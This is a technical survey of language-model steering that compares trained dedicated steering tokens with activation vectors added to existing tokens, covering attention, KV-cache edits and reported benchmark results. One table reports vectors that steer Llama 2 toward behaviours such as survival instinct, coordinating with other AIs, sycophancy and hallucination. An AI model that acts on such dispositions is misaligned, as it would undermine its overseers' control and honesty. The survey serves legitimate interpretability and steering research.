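# Steering language models with dedicated tokens or with vectors added to existing tokens

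## How a steering signal enters a language model

Steering a language model means pushing its output towards some behaviour, such as answering in Spanish or keeping to one sentence, while the model runs and without changing its weights. The familiar method is to write an instruction in the prompt. Two other methods work on the model's internal vectors. One inserts an extra token into the text to carry the signal. The other leaves the text alone and changes the vectors the model computes for the tokens already in it. These two methods are easy to confuse because both place a chosen vector somewhere inside the model. Telling them apart requires understanding how a model gets from text to a prediction.

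### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, the design that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, each embedding has 4,096 numbers. A transformer can also take input vectors that don't come from the vocabulary. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) distinguishes discrete tokens, which correspond to vocabulary entries, from soft tokens, which are arbitrary vectors fed in at the same place. The transformer's layers apply the same operations to both.

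The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this stack in terms of a residual stream: a running vector at each token position, to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately. Leaving out the rescaling that models apply between steps, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the update at position i as

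h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attn(h₁, …, hᵢ), then hᵢ(next layer) = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ).

The vector h for one position at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Layers add to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so information persists there unless a later layer actively deletes it, as Elhage and colleagues note. Activation steering relies on this. A vector added at layer 10 is still part of the sum at layer 11, and later layers may use it, ignore it or cancel it.

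### Attention, the causal mask and the cache

Each attention layer runs many heads in parallel. From the activation at each position a head computes three smaller vectors by multiplying with learned matrices: a query q = W_Q h, a key k = W_K h and a value u = W_V h. The head then compares one position's query with the keys of the available positions, turns the scores into weights, and averages the values with those weights:

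weight on position j = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ/√d), output = Σⱼ (weight on j) × uⱼ,

where d is the length of the key vectors. The key therefore determines how much attention a position receives, and the value determines what it contributes. The weights sum to one, so a position can gain attention only at the expense of others.

In a model that generates text from left to right, the causal mask lets the token at position t attend only to positions 1 to t. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without this mask, a token could attend during training to the word the model is supposed to predict.

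Because of the causal mask, new tokens never alter the activations of earlier ones. The model can therefore store the keys and values of the tokens it has processed in a key-value cache and reuse them at each step instead of recomputing them. Generated tokens draw on earlier positions through this cache, so a change to the prompt's cached keys and values continues to affect the model throughout its answer. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) steers the model with a single edit to the cached vectors. More common methods edit the residual stream, which in turn changes the cache.

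### Adding a vector and overwriting one

The basic edit to the residual stream is

h ← h + αv,

where v is a steering vector and the number α is the steering strength. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, gave an influential version of it. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the scaled difference while the model processed a different prompt. A negative α pushes the other way.

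In the attention formula, adding αv to an activation changes its key from k to k + αW_K v and its value from u to u + αW_V v (again ignoring the rescaling). The addition therefore alters both how much attention the position receives and what it passes on. A developer cannot get only one of these effects by adjusting α alone.

Overwriting is the harsher edit:

h ← v.

Overwriting an activation discards whatever the position had accumulated up to that layer. Doing this to a word of the user's question would destroy information, so researchers usually overwrite a placeholder token inserted for this purpose. Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation*, used this method to test how much of an instruction fits in one vector. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on an instruction such as "Given a country, return its capital" and formed a weighted sum of its activations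 at layer 12. In a second run, without the instruction, they overwrote a placeholder's activation at layer 2 with that sum. On simple retrieval tasks, the model then answered 85.4% of test items correctly, compared with 86.9% with the full instruction and 34.0% with the placeholder alone. On kinds of task that were not used to train the network that sets the weights, accuracy was 63.0%, compared with 95.0% with the full instruction.

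A placeholder does not oblige anyone to overwrite. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train models to answer questions about activations taken from another run, and they feed those activations in at "?" tokens by addition:

h ← h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The bars denote a vector's length, so the added vector always has the same length as the original activation. The method adds the vector because directly replacing the activation made activations grow excessively during training.

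### Choices that are easy to run together

Designing a steering method involves at least five choices: where in the sequence the signal enters, at which layer, whether it is added to the existing representation or replaces it, how long it lasts, and where the vector comes from. The distinction between tokens and vectors tends to obscure most of these choices.

The position of a steering vector and the depth at which it enters the model can be chosen separately. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, append a new token and supply its vector at the input, before the first layer. A placeholder also adds a position, but its vector can be inserted at a later layer. A vector can also be added to existing tokens at any depth, including the embedding layer, as *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language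 Models* (2022) showed by testing several injection points from the embeddings to the last step before the output. Depth matters a good deal in practice. When Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL towards talk of weddings, the vector had some effect at the first layer, worked best around layer 6 and weakened after that.

Methods also differ in how long steering lasts. Full-sequence steering adds the vector at every prompt token and every generated token, while prompt-only steering adds it at just a few prompt tokens. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) notes that practitioners often steer all generated tokens. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) edit only the first and last few tokens of the prompt. Zhu and Zhu study an intermediate case, in which steering begins at the final prompt token and may continue for a short span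 of the answer.

Some vectors are learned by gradient descent, and others are computed without training by subtracting activations. Either kind can be used at either type of position. The table compares some of these methods.

| Method | Position | Depth | Operation | Edits generated tokens? | Source of the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering token (Radevski and colleagues) | new, after the prompt | input embedding | supplies the new token's embedding | no | trained |
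| Activation Addition (Turner and colleagues) | existing prompt tokens | a chosen layer | add | no | computed from a pair of prompts |
| Prompt-only vector (Bao and colleagues) | existing, first and last prompt tokens | one middle layer | add | no | trained, together with its strength |
| Full-sequence vector (Bao and colleagues) | every token | one middle layer | add | yes | trained |
| Prompt compression (Ardoin and colleagues) | new placeholder | layer 2 | overwrite | no | weighted sum of activations, with trained weighting |
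| Activation Oracles (Karvonen and colleagues) | new placeholders | after layer 2 | add at matched length | no | activations from another run |

Comparisons between methods often change several design choices at once. For example, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that on Qwen3-8B, every run that replaced a token's embedding did significantly worse than runs that added the vector after the second layer. The two designs also differed in depth and in how they scaled the vector, and there was no formal ablation, so the result does not isolate the effect of replacing rather than adding. The paper's proposed explanation concerns depth. Any comparison between a trained steering token and an untrained vector added throughout generation needs the same caution.

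Bao and colleagues found that vectors added to the full sequence and vectors added only to the prompt work by different mechanisms and have different best directions. A vector tuned for one placement may do badly in another for that reason alone, so moving a fixed vector between placements is not always a fair way to compare them.

### One request, three ways

Suppose a user asks "Why can't penguins fly?" and the answer should come in Spanish.

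A written instruction such as "Answer in Spanish," placed after a question, adds several token positions to the prompt, each with an ordinary embedding from the vocabulary. As the new tokens pass through the layers, they attend to the question and to one another, and later tokens can attend to both the question and the instruction. The instruction adds activations at the new positions but doesn't change the question's activations.

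A steering token replaces the written instruction with a single new position in the input. Radevski and colleagues freeze the whole model and train only this token's embedding, so that the model's output resembles what it would produce after the written instruction. The embedding is the same for every question, but the steering token attends to the question like any other token. Above the first attention layer, its activations after a question about penguins will therefore differ from those after one about tax, and later tokens attend to these context-dependent activations.

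Adding a vector leaves the text unchanged. To steer a model towards Spanish, a developer might compute the vector by subtracting activations on English text from activations on Spanish text. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) did this for Dutch, and Akar did it for German. If the developer adds the vector at the last prompt token in layer 12, the activations at that position change from layer 12 upwards. Activations in lower layers, and in every layer at earlier positions, stay the same. The developer has to search for a suitable layer, because in the multilingual experiments, which covered steering by topic as well as by language, only 20 to 40 per cent of layers on average allowed successful steering.

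Chat models wrap the user's text in a template, with extra tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, so the last prompt token is often a template token rather than the question mark. The model predicts the first word of its answer from this last token. A vector added there affects that prediction directly, while a steering token placed before the template's closing tokens affects it through attention. In all three versions, once the model has produced a Spanish word or two, those words become part of the context and also make further Spanish more likely.

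### What isolation means

A steering token appended to a prompt doesn't change the model's activations on that prompt, which advocates of dedicated tokens can cite as an advantage. This follows from the causal mask. Suppose the prompt occupies positions 1 to n and the steering token is at position n + 1. The embeddings at positions 1 to n are the same with or without the steering token. Each layer computes the activation at position i only from positions 1 to i, so if the prompt's activations are the same going into a layer, they are the same coming out. The prompt's activations are therefore identical in every layer, and so are its cached keys and values.

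It has no such isolation from what comes after. Take a later position, hold its query and the other keys and values fixed, and let o be a head's output there without the steering token. If the steering token, with value u, now receives a share w of the attention, the output becomes

(1 − w)·o + w·u.

When a later position gives the steering token an attention weight w of 0.1, every other token keeps nine tenths of the weight it had. Such changes compound across many heads and layers, because they shift the later position's activation and therefore the queries it forms in higher layers. The steering token works through these changes, so isolation protects the model's representation of the prompt but not the computation of the answer.

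Token order therefore matters as much as whether the steering token is separate. A token placed before the query can alter all of the query's activations from the first attention layer onwards, because every later token can attend to it. Ardoin and colleagues put their placeholder before the query, so it can alter the query's activations even though it has its own position.

Adding a vector at the last prompt token leaves positions 1 to n − 1 unchanged, for the same reason that appending a token does. At position n, however, a mixture of the old content and the steering signal replaces the model's unsteered activation from the edited layer upwards. When Bao and colleagues also edit the first tokens of a prompt, the change can spread to every prompt token that follows. Full-sequence steering changes every position.

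How much these differences should affect the choice between dedicated tokens and added vectors depends on three questions. The first is whether a signal with its own position interferes less with the model's other computation than one added to a token that already carries information. The second is whether several tokens combine better than several vectors when a user wants, for example, Spanish, fifty words and no capital letters at once. The third is whether an embedding that no text ever produced takes the model further from its training conditions than an activation pushed outside its usual range.

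## The case for dedicated steering tokens

Written instructions already work for steering language models. A steering token replaces the instruction's words with one trained vector, but it still has its own position in the sequence, and later tokens attend to it just as they attend to the words of an instruction. Advocates of steering tokens therefore expect them to behave much as instructions do.

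Radevski and colleagues compare steering tokens with fine-tuning and prompting. Fine-tuning can damage abilities the model already has, and it scales badly when users want to combine behaviours, because ten behaviours that can be switched on and off independently would require up to 1,024 fine-tuned models. Prompting needs no training, but two wordings of the same request can produce different behaviour. Steering tokens leave all the model's weights frozen and need only one vector per behaviour, which a developer can train on many wordings of the instruction.

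Steering vectors share some of these advantages, since they also leave the weights frozen and are only a few thousand numbers long. The argument for tokens over vectors therefore depends on the token having its own position in the sequence. A token appended to a prompt leaves all earlier activations unchanged, and each attention head at a later position weights the token against everything else it can attend to. An added vector changes the residual stream at its position directly, without this weighting. Radevski and colleagues also argue that working in the input space makes behaviours easier to combine, which they test with a separately trained composition token.

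### From soft prompts to single tokens

Steering tokens derive from soft prompts, which are trained input vectors that need not match any word. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant introduced prompt tuning in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021), where they froze a model and trained a short run of input vectors on examples of a single task. In *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), Li and Liang also froze the model, but they trained vectors for every layer. Radevski and colleagues distinguish their method from soft prompting partly by saying that soft prompts usually add parameters in each layer, which is true of prefix-tuning but not of prompt tuning. They accept that "postfix tuning" accurately describes their mechanism, and say the novelty is in composition.

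Prompt tuning and prefix-tuning teach a model a task from labelled answers. Mu, Li and Goodman, in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023), aimed instead to compress an instruction into gist tokens. They changed the attention pattern during training so that the gist tokens could attend to the instruction but the answer could attend only to the gist tokens, so anything the answer needed from the instruction had to pass through them.

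Dong, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs*, compressed prompts of up to 3,000 tokens into a single Behavior-Equivalent Token. Earlier researchers had trained single "memory tokens" that made a model reproduce thousands of tokens of text, but those tokens were poor substitutes for the text. A memory token has to encode both the content of a prompt and an implicit command to recite it, and a developer who wants the model to follow the prompt doesn't need the command.

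Dong and colleagues use separate tokens for a prompt's content and the command to repeat it. They first train a general-purpose token that makes a frozen model repeat whatever text comes before it. They then train the Behavior-Equivalent Token with two objectives. The model should reproduce the original prompt when the repeating token follows the Behavior-Equivalent Token. When a user's query follows it instead, the model should give the same next-word probabilities as it would if the query followed the full prompt. The second objective gets 90% of the weight in the loss. After training, they discard the repeating token and put the Behavior-Equivalent Token in front of each query.

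They tested the method on role-play, where a judge model compared each answer with a reference answer, and on school maths problems, where the prompt contains worked examples. Across four models and both tasks, the single token kept an average of 98.9% of the full prompt's score. This percentage overstates the token's effect when a model already does well without a prompt. Llama-3.1-8B won 60.4% of role-play comparisons with no prompt, 69.3% with the full prompt and 66.2% with the token, so the token kept 95% of the full prompt's score but only about 65% of its improvement over no prompt. The token did much better on Qwen3-4B, where it kept about 97% of the improvement. That model's win rate rose from 38.8% with no prompt to 94.5% with the full prompt and 92.9% with the token.

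The same experiments show that a dedicated token's success depends heavily on how it is trained, even when the position and size of the signal stay fixed. For role-play on Qwen3-4B, a single token trained only to recite the prompt won 52.2% of comparisons. One trained on labelled answers, as in prompt tuning, won 65.5%, and one trained to match the full prompt's probabilities won 71.8%. Adding the reconstruction objective to the last method raised the win rate to 92.9%. Soft prompts of 4 and 16 tokens won 45.4% and 40.2%, so using more positions didn't make up for weaker training.

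### Training one steering token

Radevski and colleagues use a simpler method because their instructions are short. They use self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate its own behaviour under different conditions. The same frozen model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a question followed by a written instruction, such as "Answer in Spanish", while the student receives the question followed by the steering token.

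The training data for one behaviour consists of 50,000 questions. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, strips any existing constraints from each question and then writes an answer that follows the instruction. Neither teacher nor student writes anything during training. Both read the same answer, and at each word they assign probabilities to every token that could come next. If x is the question, y the answer, I the instruction and b the steering token, the loss is

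loss = T² × KL( P_teacher(y | x, I) ‖ P_student(y | x, b) ), where P = softmax(logits / T).

The logits are the raw scores the model gives to possible next tokens, and softmax turns them into probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when they match. The sum covers only the answer tokens. Gradient descent then updates only the steering token's embedding.

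The temperature T flattens the probabilities before the comparison. Suppose the teacher scores one word 10 points above another. At a temperature of 1, the first word is about 22,000 times as likely as the second, so the less likely word would hardly affect the loss. Radevski and colleagues set T to 10, which cuts the ratio to about 2.7. The student then has to match the teacher's ranking of unlikely words as well as its top-ranked word. The factor T² compensates for the smaller gradients that a high temperature produces.

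Two further choices tie the token to the meaning of the instruction. Each behaviour has ten paraphrases, such as "Reply in Spanish" and "Provide a Spanish response", and each training example uses one at random, which makes the token less likely to encode the quirks of a single wording. The token's embedding also starts at the mean of the embeddings of the instruction's tokens, so training begins in a region of the input space that the model associates with the right words.

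### How well one token works

Radevski and colleagues tested 15 behaviours that a program can check, covering the answer's language, length in words, capitalisation and number of sentences. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed the requested behaviour when only one was requested, averaged over all 15.

| Model | Written instruction | Steering token | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
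| Llama-3B | 92.0 | 93.4 | 95.5 |
| Llama-8B | 90.4 | 91.1 | 94.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.2 | 92.7 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.7 | 92.0 | 91.5 |

The steering token and the instruction are within 1.4 percentage points of each other on every model. Training is meant to produce rough parity, since the student learns to reproduce what the instruction does. The result is still substantial, because one vector replaces a phrase and the model's weights never change. Accuracy is lower on four behaviours that the paper labels "unseen": German, title case, 70 to 90 words, and three sentences. On Qwen3-8B, for example, the token reaches 83.2% and the instruction 81.6%. These behaviours were unseen in the training of the composition token, but each had its own trained steering token, so the figures don't show a steering token generalising to a behaviour it was never trained on.

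Using the token and the instruction together improves both Llama models by two to four points over using either alone, but makes little difference on Qwen. The token may carry something the instruction lacks, or saying the same thing twice may make a weaker model more likely to comply. The single-behaviour comparison doesn't include a control with the instruction written twice, which would help separate these explanations.

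The comparison doesn't include activation steering either. For single behaviours, Radevski and colleagues rely on an earlier finding by Stolfo and colleagues that steering vectors used alone do far worse than written instructions. Those vectors came from subtracting activations, without any training. A trained token that matches an instruction therefore beats these untrained vectors, but it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the token's position and how much from its training. The experiments also tested only behaviours involving language, length or format. They don't show whether a token does as well on tone or honesty, which is harder to check.

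### Placeholder tokens

With a placeholder token, a developer gets a separate position without training an embedding. The developer can write in a vector taken directly from the model's middle layers, where activations carry information about meaning that no single word's embedding holds.

Researchers developed this device mainly to read activations. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) runs a model on one text and copies an activation from it over a "?" in a second prompt, which is designed to make the model put the activation's content into words. When the activation came from the last token of "Alexander the Great", the descriptions moved over successive layers from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander, which suggests that the model resolved the name gradually across layers. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) used a similar method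 on Llama-2-70B-Chat. It overwrote five placeholders with the same activation at layer 3 and asked the model to summarise the "message" they made up. In a text-game test, the model's answers recovered 60 to 80% of the facts about objects' states, roughly as many as a linear classifier trained on 100 examples.

Both methods overwrite the placeholder without training the model. An activation from a late layer wouldn't obviously make sense at layer 3, but Chen and colleagues suggest that the layers share a representation because they all add their output to the same residual stream.

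Other researchers train the reading model to handle the foreign vectors. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) fine-tunes a model on activations paired with questions and answers about them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents this fine-tuning as a remedy for a weakness of methods like Patchscopes, which give a model inputs unlike those it was trained on. Karvonen and colleagues report that Pan and colleagues overwrite the placeholder. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, they switched to addition because the activations at the placeholders grew too much before the replacement. The activations had grown 20-fold when the replacement came after the first layer and 100,000-fold when it came after the second.

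Their objection to overwriting is thus about the stability of training, so it doesn't apply to a frozen model, whose weights can't drift in this way. It isn't decisive for trained models either, since Karvonen and colleagues' Claude Haiku 3.5 version overwrites the activation at an early layer with a vector rescaled to a constant length. That version also trains all the model's parameters, while the others train small adapters. The additive version has no settled depth or strength either. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) adds activations at layer 18 with a fixed coefficient of 1, while *Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes a larger injection than Karvonen and colleagues used.

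Patchscopes and SelfIE show that a frozen model can extract a good deal of information from a vector at a position of its own, through ordinary attention. This only partly supports using such vectors for steering. In a reading experiment, the prompt directs the model to use the placeholder, for instance with an instruction to repeat the previous message, whereas a steering signal has to influence an answer to a question that never mentions it. Activation Oracles also change the reading model's weights, so their success can't be credited to a frozen model. Even the control methods that Chen and colleagues propose alongside SelfIE adjust the weights of one layer and use the placeholder only to interpret what that layer represents.

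The prompt-compression experiment by Ardoin and colleagues is the closest test of using a placeholder for steering. Its results suggest that a placeholder can carry an instruction to a frozen model, but not yet as reliably as a written prompt.

### How far the isolation goes

Isolation is the most distinctive argument for steering tokens, but the answer isn't isolated from the steering token, which takes a share of the attention at later positions. Radevski and colleagues don't measure this share.

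A simplified calculation shows how the share could change. Suppose a head scores the steering token 3 points above each of n other positions, which all have equal scores. The steering token's share of the attention is then

e³ / (e³ + n).

With 50 other positions, this is about 29%, and with 500 it is about 4%. Real attention heads don't score all other positions equally, and training can raise the steering token's score. But the formula shows that a token at one fixed position competes with more text as an answer grows, whereas full-sequence steering applies its vector at every new token. Written instructions face the same competition and often still work. Radevski and colleagues capped answers at 256 tokens, so their experiments provide little evidence on whether one token can maintain a behaviour through several pages.

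A steering token's signal is also harder to control because it reaches later tokens through attention. A developer can double the strength of an added vector, but a steering token has no equivalent setting. Doubling its embedding wouldn't double its effect, because transformers rescale each activation before computing keys and values from it. The steering token's activations also vary with the question before it. This may be a strength, since the signal for "answer in three sentences" can adapt to the question, but it also means that inspecting the embedding doesn't show a developer the signal that later tokens will receive.

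It is also unclear how much the isolation contributes to the results. Dong and colleagues put their token before the query, where it can change the activations of every word the user writes, and it still does nearly as well as a full system prompt in most of their tests. System prompts also come before the query and affect it in the same way. A token can evidently steer well while changing the query's activations, at least when it is well trained. To show that isolation itself helps, an experimenter would need to train tokens before and after the query in the same way and compare their effects on unrelated abilities.

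### The cost of training

A steering token has to be retrained whenever the behaviour changes, while a written instruction needs no training and can be changed by editing a sentence. Radevski and colleagues' recipe requires 750,000 question-and-answer pairs for 15 behaviours, and the model processes each pair twice as a student. Tokens also have to be trained separately for each model, because an embedding trained for one model has no established meaning in another's input space. Dong and colleagues likewise train their repeating token once per model and a new Behavior-Equivalent Token for every prompt.

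Training a dedicated token can still take little data and computation. Dong and colleagues found that 100 to 180 user queries were enough to train a good one. They estimate that after about 481 uses, skipping the long prompt saves as much computation as the training took. On maths problems, where the prompt is about 1,584 tokens long, the dedicated token cut the wait for the first word of an answer by 28 to 59%, depending on the model. On role-play, where the prompt is about 337 tokens long, it cut the wait by 10 to 23%.

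These savings depend on the length of the prompt that the token replaces. "Answer in Spanish" is only a few tokens long, so replacing it with a steering token saves almost no computation, even if people use it often. For short instructions, training a token is worthwhile only if it steers more reliably or combines better with other tokens, and the single-behaviour results show little gain in reliability. Training a token also requires computing gradients through the whole model, while a steering vector computed by subtracting activations needs only a few forward passes.

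## The case for adding vectors to existing tokens

Supporters point out that steering vectors take less compute to create than steering tokens. With only a few forward passes, a developer can try an idea in minutes and drop it if it fails. Supporters also argue that a vector can enter at the layer where the model represents the relevant concept, whereas a steering token enters at the input and relies on the lower layers to build that representation. They add that the developer can set a vector's strength to any value and that a vector takes up no room in the context.

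### Searching for a vector

Some early evidence about depth came from a method that wasn't cheap at all. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters asked whether one vector could make a frozen model produce a chosen sentence. They used the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers. For each target sentence x, they started from a random vector z and used gradient descent to maximise

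Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z),

which is the log-probability of the sentence with z added to the model's activations. They then gave the model only a start-of-text token and the vector, and compared its output with the target using BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences on which a perfect copy scores 100.

Adding the vector after attention in layer 6 gave a score of 99.8, even when it was added only at the first step. Adding it to the embedding at every step gave 34.0, and adding it just before the output gave 6.7. A single edit in the middle of the network could therefore determine a whole sentence, while edits at either end mostly failed. The paper suggests that edits at the input failed because embeddings capture only low-level information.

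This result favours middle layers, but it doesn't show that a steering token would fail, because adding a vector to every embedding distorts the words already there, whereas a steering token has its own position. Reproducing one sentence is also a different task from changing a behaviour across many answers. To change the sentiment of restaurant reviews, Subramani, Suresh and Peters averaged the vectors of 100 positive reviews and of 100 negative ones, then applied the difference between the two averages to other reviews. At a strength of 1.5, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". At the same strength in the opposite direction, a review praising the taste turned into a loop about "bitter taste".

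### Activation addition

Turner and colleagues dropped gradient descent. Their method, activation addition, needs only a pair of short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". If one prompt has fewer tokens, the developer pads it on the right with spaces until the lengths match. The developer then subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's at each position, producing one vector per position.

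The developer adds these vectors to the user's prompt, starting at its first token. Both short prompts begin with the same start-of-text token, where the difference is zero, so a pair of one-word prompts changes only the first word or so of the user's text. The model generates words from later, unedited positions, which the vectors can affect only through attention, as a steering token at the front of the prompt would.

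Turner and colleagues found that the steering effect grew when they added the vectors later in the prompt, but that editing the last position reliably broke the model's syntax. They suggest that an edit there may prevent the model from integrating the signal through its usual attention mechanism.

They also tested whether a steering vector does more than word embeddings alone. Adding the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at layer 20 of GPT-2-XL produced angry text. Adding the difference between the two words' embeddings at layer 20 had a very small effect at most. A vector taken from layer 2 worked better but erratically, producing insults in some samples and compliments in others. The lower layers evidently add something that the raw embeddings lack. But an inserted token would pass through those layers too, so the experiment doesn't rule out a token with the same effect. Early activations are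 also much shorter vectors than later ones, which may partly explain the weak effects.

In a second test, Turner and colleagues compared a wedding vector with the word "weddings" placed in front of each sentence. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On sentences about weddings, the vector reduced perplexity to 0.875 times its normal value and the word reduced it to 0.890 times. On unrelated sentences, the vector left perplexity almost unchanged, at 0.994 times normal, while the word raised it to 1.132 times. The vector gave about the same benefit with much less disruption. However, a bare word in front of an unrelated sentence is a strange prompt, and the test included neither a proper instruction nor a trained token.

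The strength of an added vector can be varied continuously, whereas a word is either in the prompt or not. In an earlier version of *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues argued that the method generalises prompt engineering because it puts weights on tokens. The current version omits that claim but still speculates that vectors can produce behaviour that no prompt can. For example, a model that has seen eloquent prose and mathematical prose, but never the two together, may correctly treat eloquent mathematics as improbable after any prompt. Adding vectors might still activate both abilities, though the paper doesn't test this example.

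The measured effects varied in size. On Llama-3-8B, the "Love" minus "Hate" vector raised the share of negative film reviews that the model continued positively from 41.7% to 66.9%, but reduced the toxicity score of the model's text only from 0.114 to 0.108. On OPT, an older model, the vector reduced toxicity from 0.134 to 0.112, while a prompting baseline raised it to 0.200. The prompting result is weak evidence against using instructions, because OPT was not trained to follow them.

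Some vectors didn't work. "Love" minus a blank prompt had no useful effect, although "Love" minus "Hate" did. A vector built from a rule about what to say after the word "goose" produced garbled text. When Turner and colleagues repeated their demonstrations on Llama-13B, the anger vector failed, and so did one that had made GPT-2-XL write as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

### Averaging over many pairs

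A vector from a single pair of prompts also picks up whatever else differs between them. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question with two different answer letters appended, one for the behaviour and one for its opposite. If a⁺ and a⁻ are the activations at the answer letter, the steering vector is

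v = (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻).

Suppose a model's activations had only three numbers each, and a developer had three pairs of prompts:

| Pair | With the behaviour | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 5, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 4, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 3, 4) | (1, 0, 2) | (−1, 3, 2) |
| 3 | (3, 6, 2) | (3, 1, 4) | (0, 5, −2) |
| Mean | | | (0, 4, 0) |

The first and third numbers vary from pair to pair for reasons unrelated to the behaviour, and averaging cancels these variations. Only the second number differs consistently. Adding the vector to an activation of (1, 2, 3) gives (1, 4, 3) at a steering strength of 0.5 and (1, 0, 3) at −0.5. A vector from the first pair alone would also have changed the first number. But averaging can't remove anything that differs consistently between the two sets. If the answer showing the behaviour were always labelled "A", the vector would partly encode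 the letter.

Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the user's prompt, so each generated token receives it. Turner and colleagues had found that editing the last position broke the syntax, and each generated token is in the last position when the model produces it. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because the models, vectors and strengths differed. But Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that steering so many positions limits how strong the vector can be before the text deteriorates, and they suggest steering fewer, as prompt-only steering does.

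Their experiments also give the best evidence about which layer to steer. In Llama 2 7B Chat, activations for refusing and complying answers separated abruptly at layer 10, and steering worked best around layer 13. A vector taken from layer 13 also worked at other layers, and worked better at some earlier ones. Its effect dropped steeply around layer 17, perhaps because the model had already used the relevant information by then.

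The table compares the vector with a system prompt asking for each behaviour, using Llama 2 13B Chat. Each value is the average probability the model gave to the answer matching the behaviour, over 50 questions.

| Behaviour | Neither | System prompt | Vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Accepting correction | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
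| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The vector alone beat the system prompt on four of the seven behaviours, and using both gave the highest score on five. Computing a vector took less than five minutes on one GPU. These figures are the strongest evidence that an untrained vector can compete with an instruction. However, the test questions had the same format as those used to make the vectors, and Panickssery and colleagues accept that better prompts might have had a larger effect.

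### Editing the key-value cache

Steering each new token also lets the effect build up. An edit at layer 13 changes what layer 14 receives, and the next generated token inherits the results before it receives an edit of its own. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, avoid this by changing stored keys and values once, after the model has read the prompt:

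K ← K + cₖSₖ, V ← V + cᵥSᵥ.

Sₖ and Sᵥ are averaged differences, like those in contrastive activation addition, and cₖ and cᵥ are their separate strengths. The model doesn't process the stored keys and values again, so changing them at one layer doesn't change those at higher layers, and a developer can edit every layer without the edits compounding. Separate strengths also let the developer change what a position contributes without changing how much attention it receives. In *Knowledge Packs* (2026), changing the values alone was enough to steer two models, and changing them only in the middle third of the layers produced the full effect.

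Belitsky and colleagues used their method to make small models reason step by step. They collected keys and values at the last token of two sets of prompts, one whose worked examples included reasoning and one whose examples gave only answers, and subtracted the second set from the first. The model predicts the first word of the answer while it is still filling the cache, so an edit made afterward would come too late to affect that word. They therefore appended a neutral token, such as a newline, so that the edited entry would already be in the cache when the model began its answer. Their method thus also needs an extra token, although it stores the signal at an existing one.

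Across six models and four sets of questions, cache steering improved accuracy in 20 of the 24 combinations when the model always picked its most likely next token. It beat ordinary activation steering in 19 combinations and a written request for step-by-step reasoning in 13. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, all six models improved, and Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 74.3% to 79.3%.

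The results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, were much weaker, although step-by-step reasoning ought to help there. The average gain was below 0.1 percentage points, and when the models sampled their words at random, five of the six did slightly worse with cache steering than without it. Qwen2-0.5B scored 17.4% unsteered, 18.0% with cache steering and 24.9% with the written request. Cache steering's advantage over activation steering can't be attributed to the cache alone, because cache steering makes one edit across all layers, while activation steering typically edits a single layer at every step.

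### Vectors against prompts

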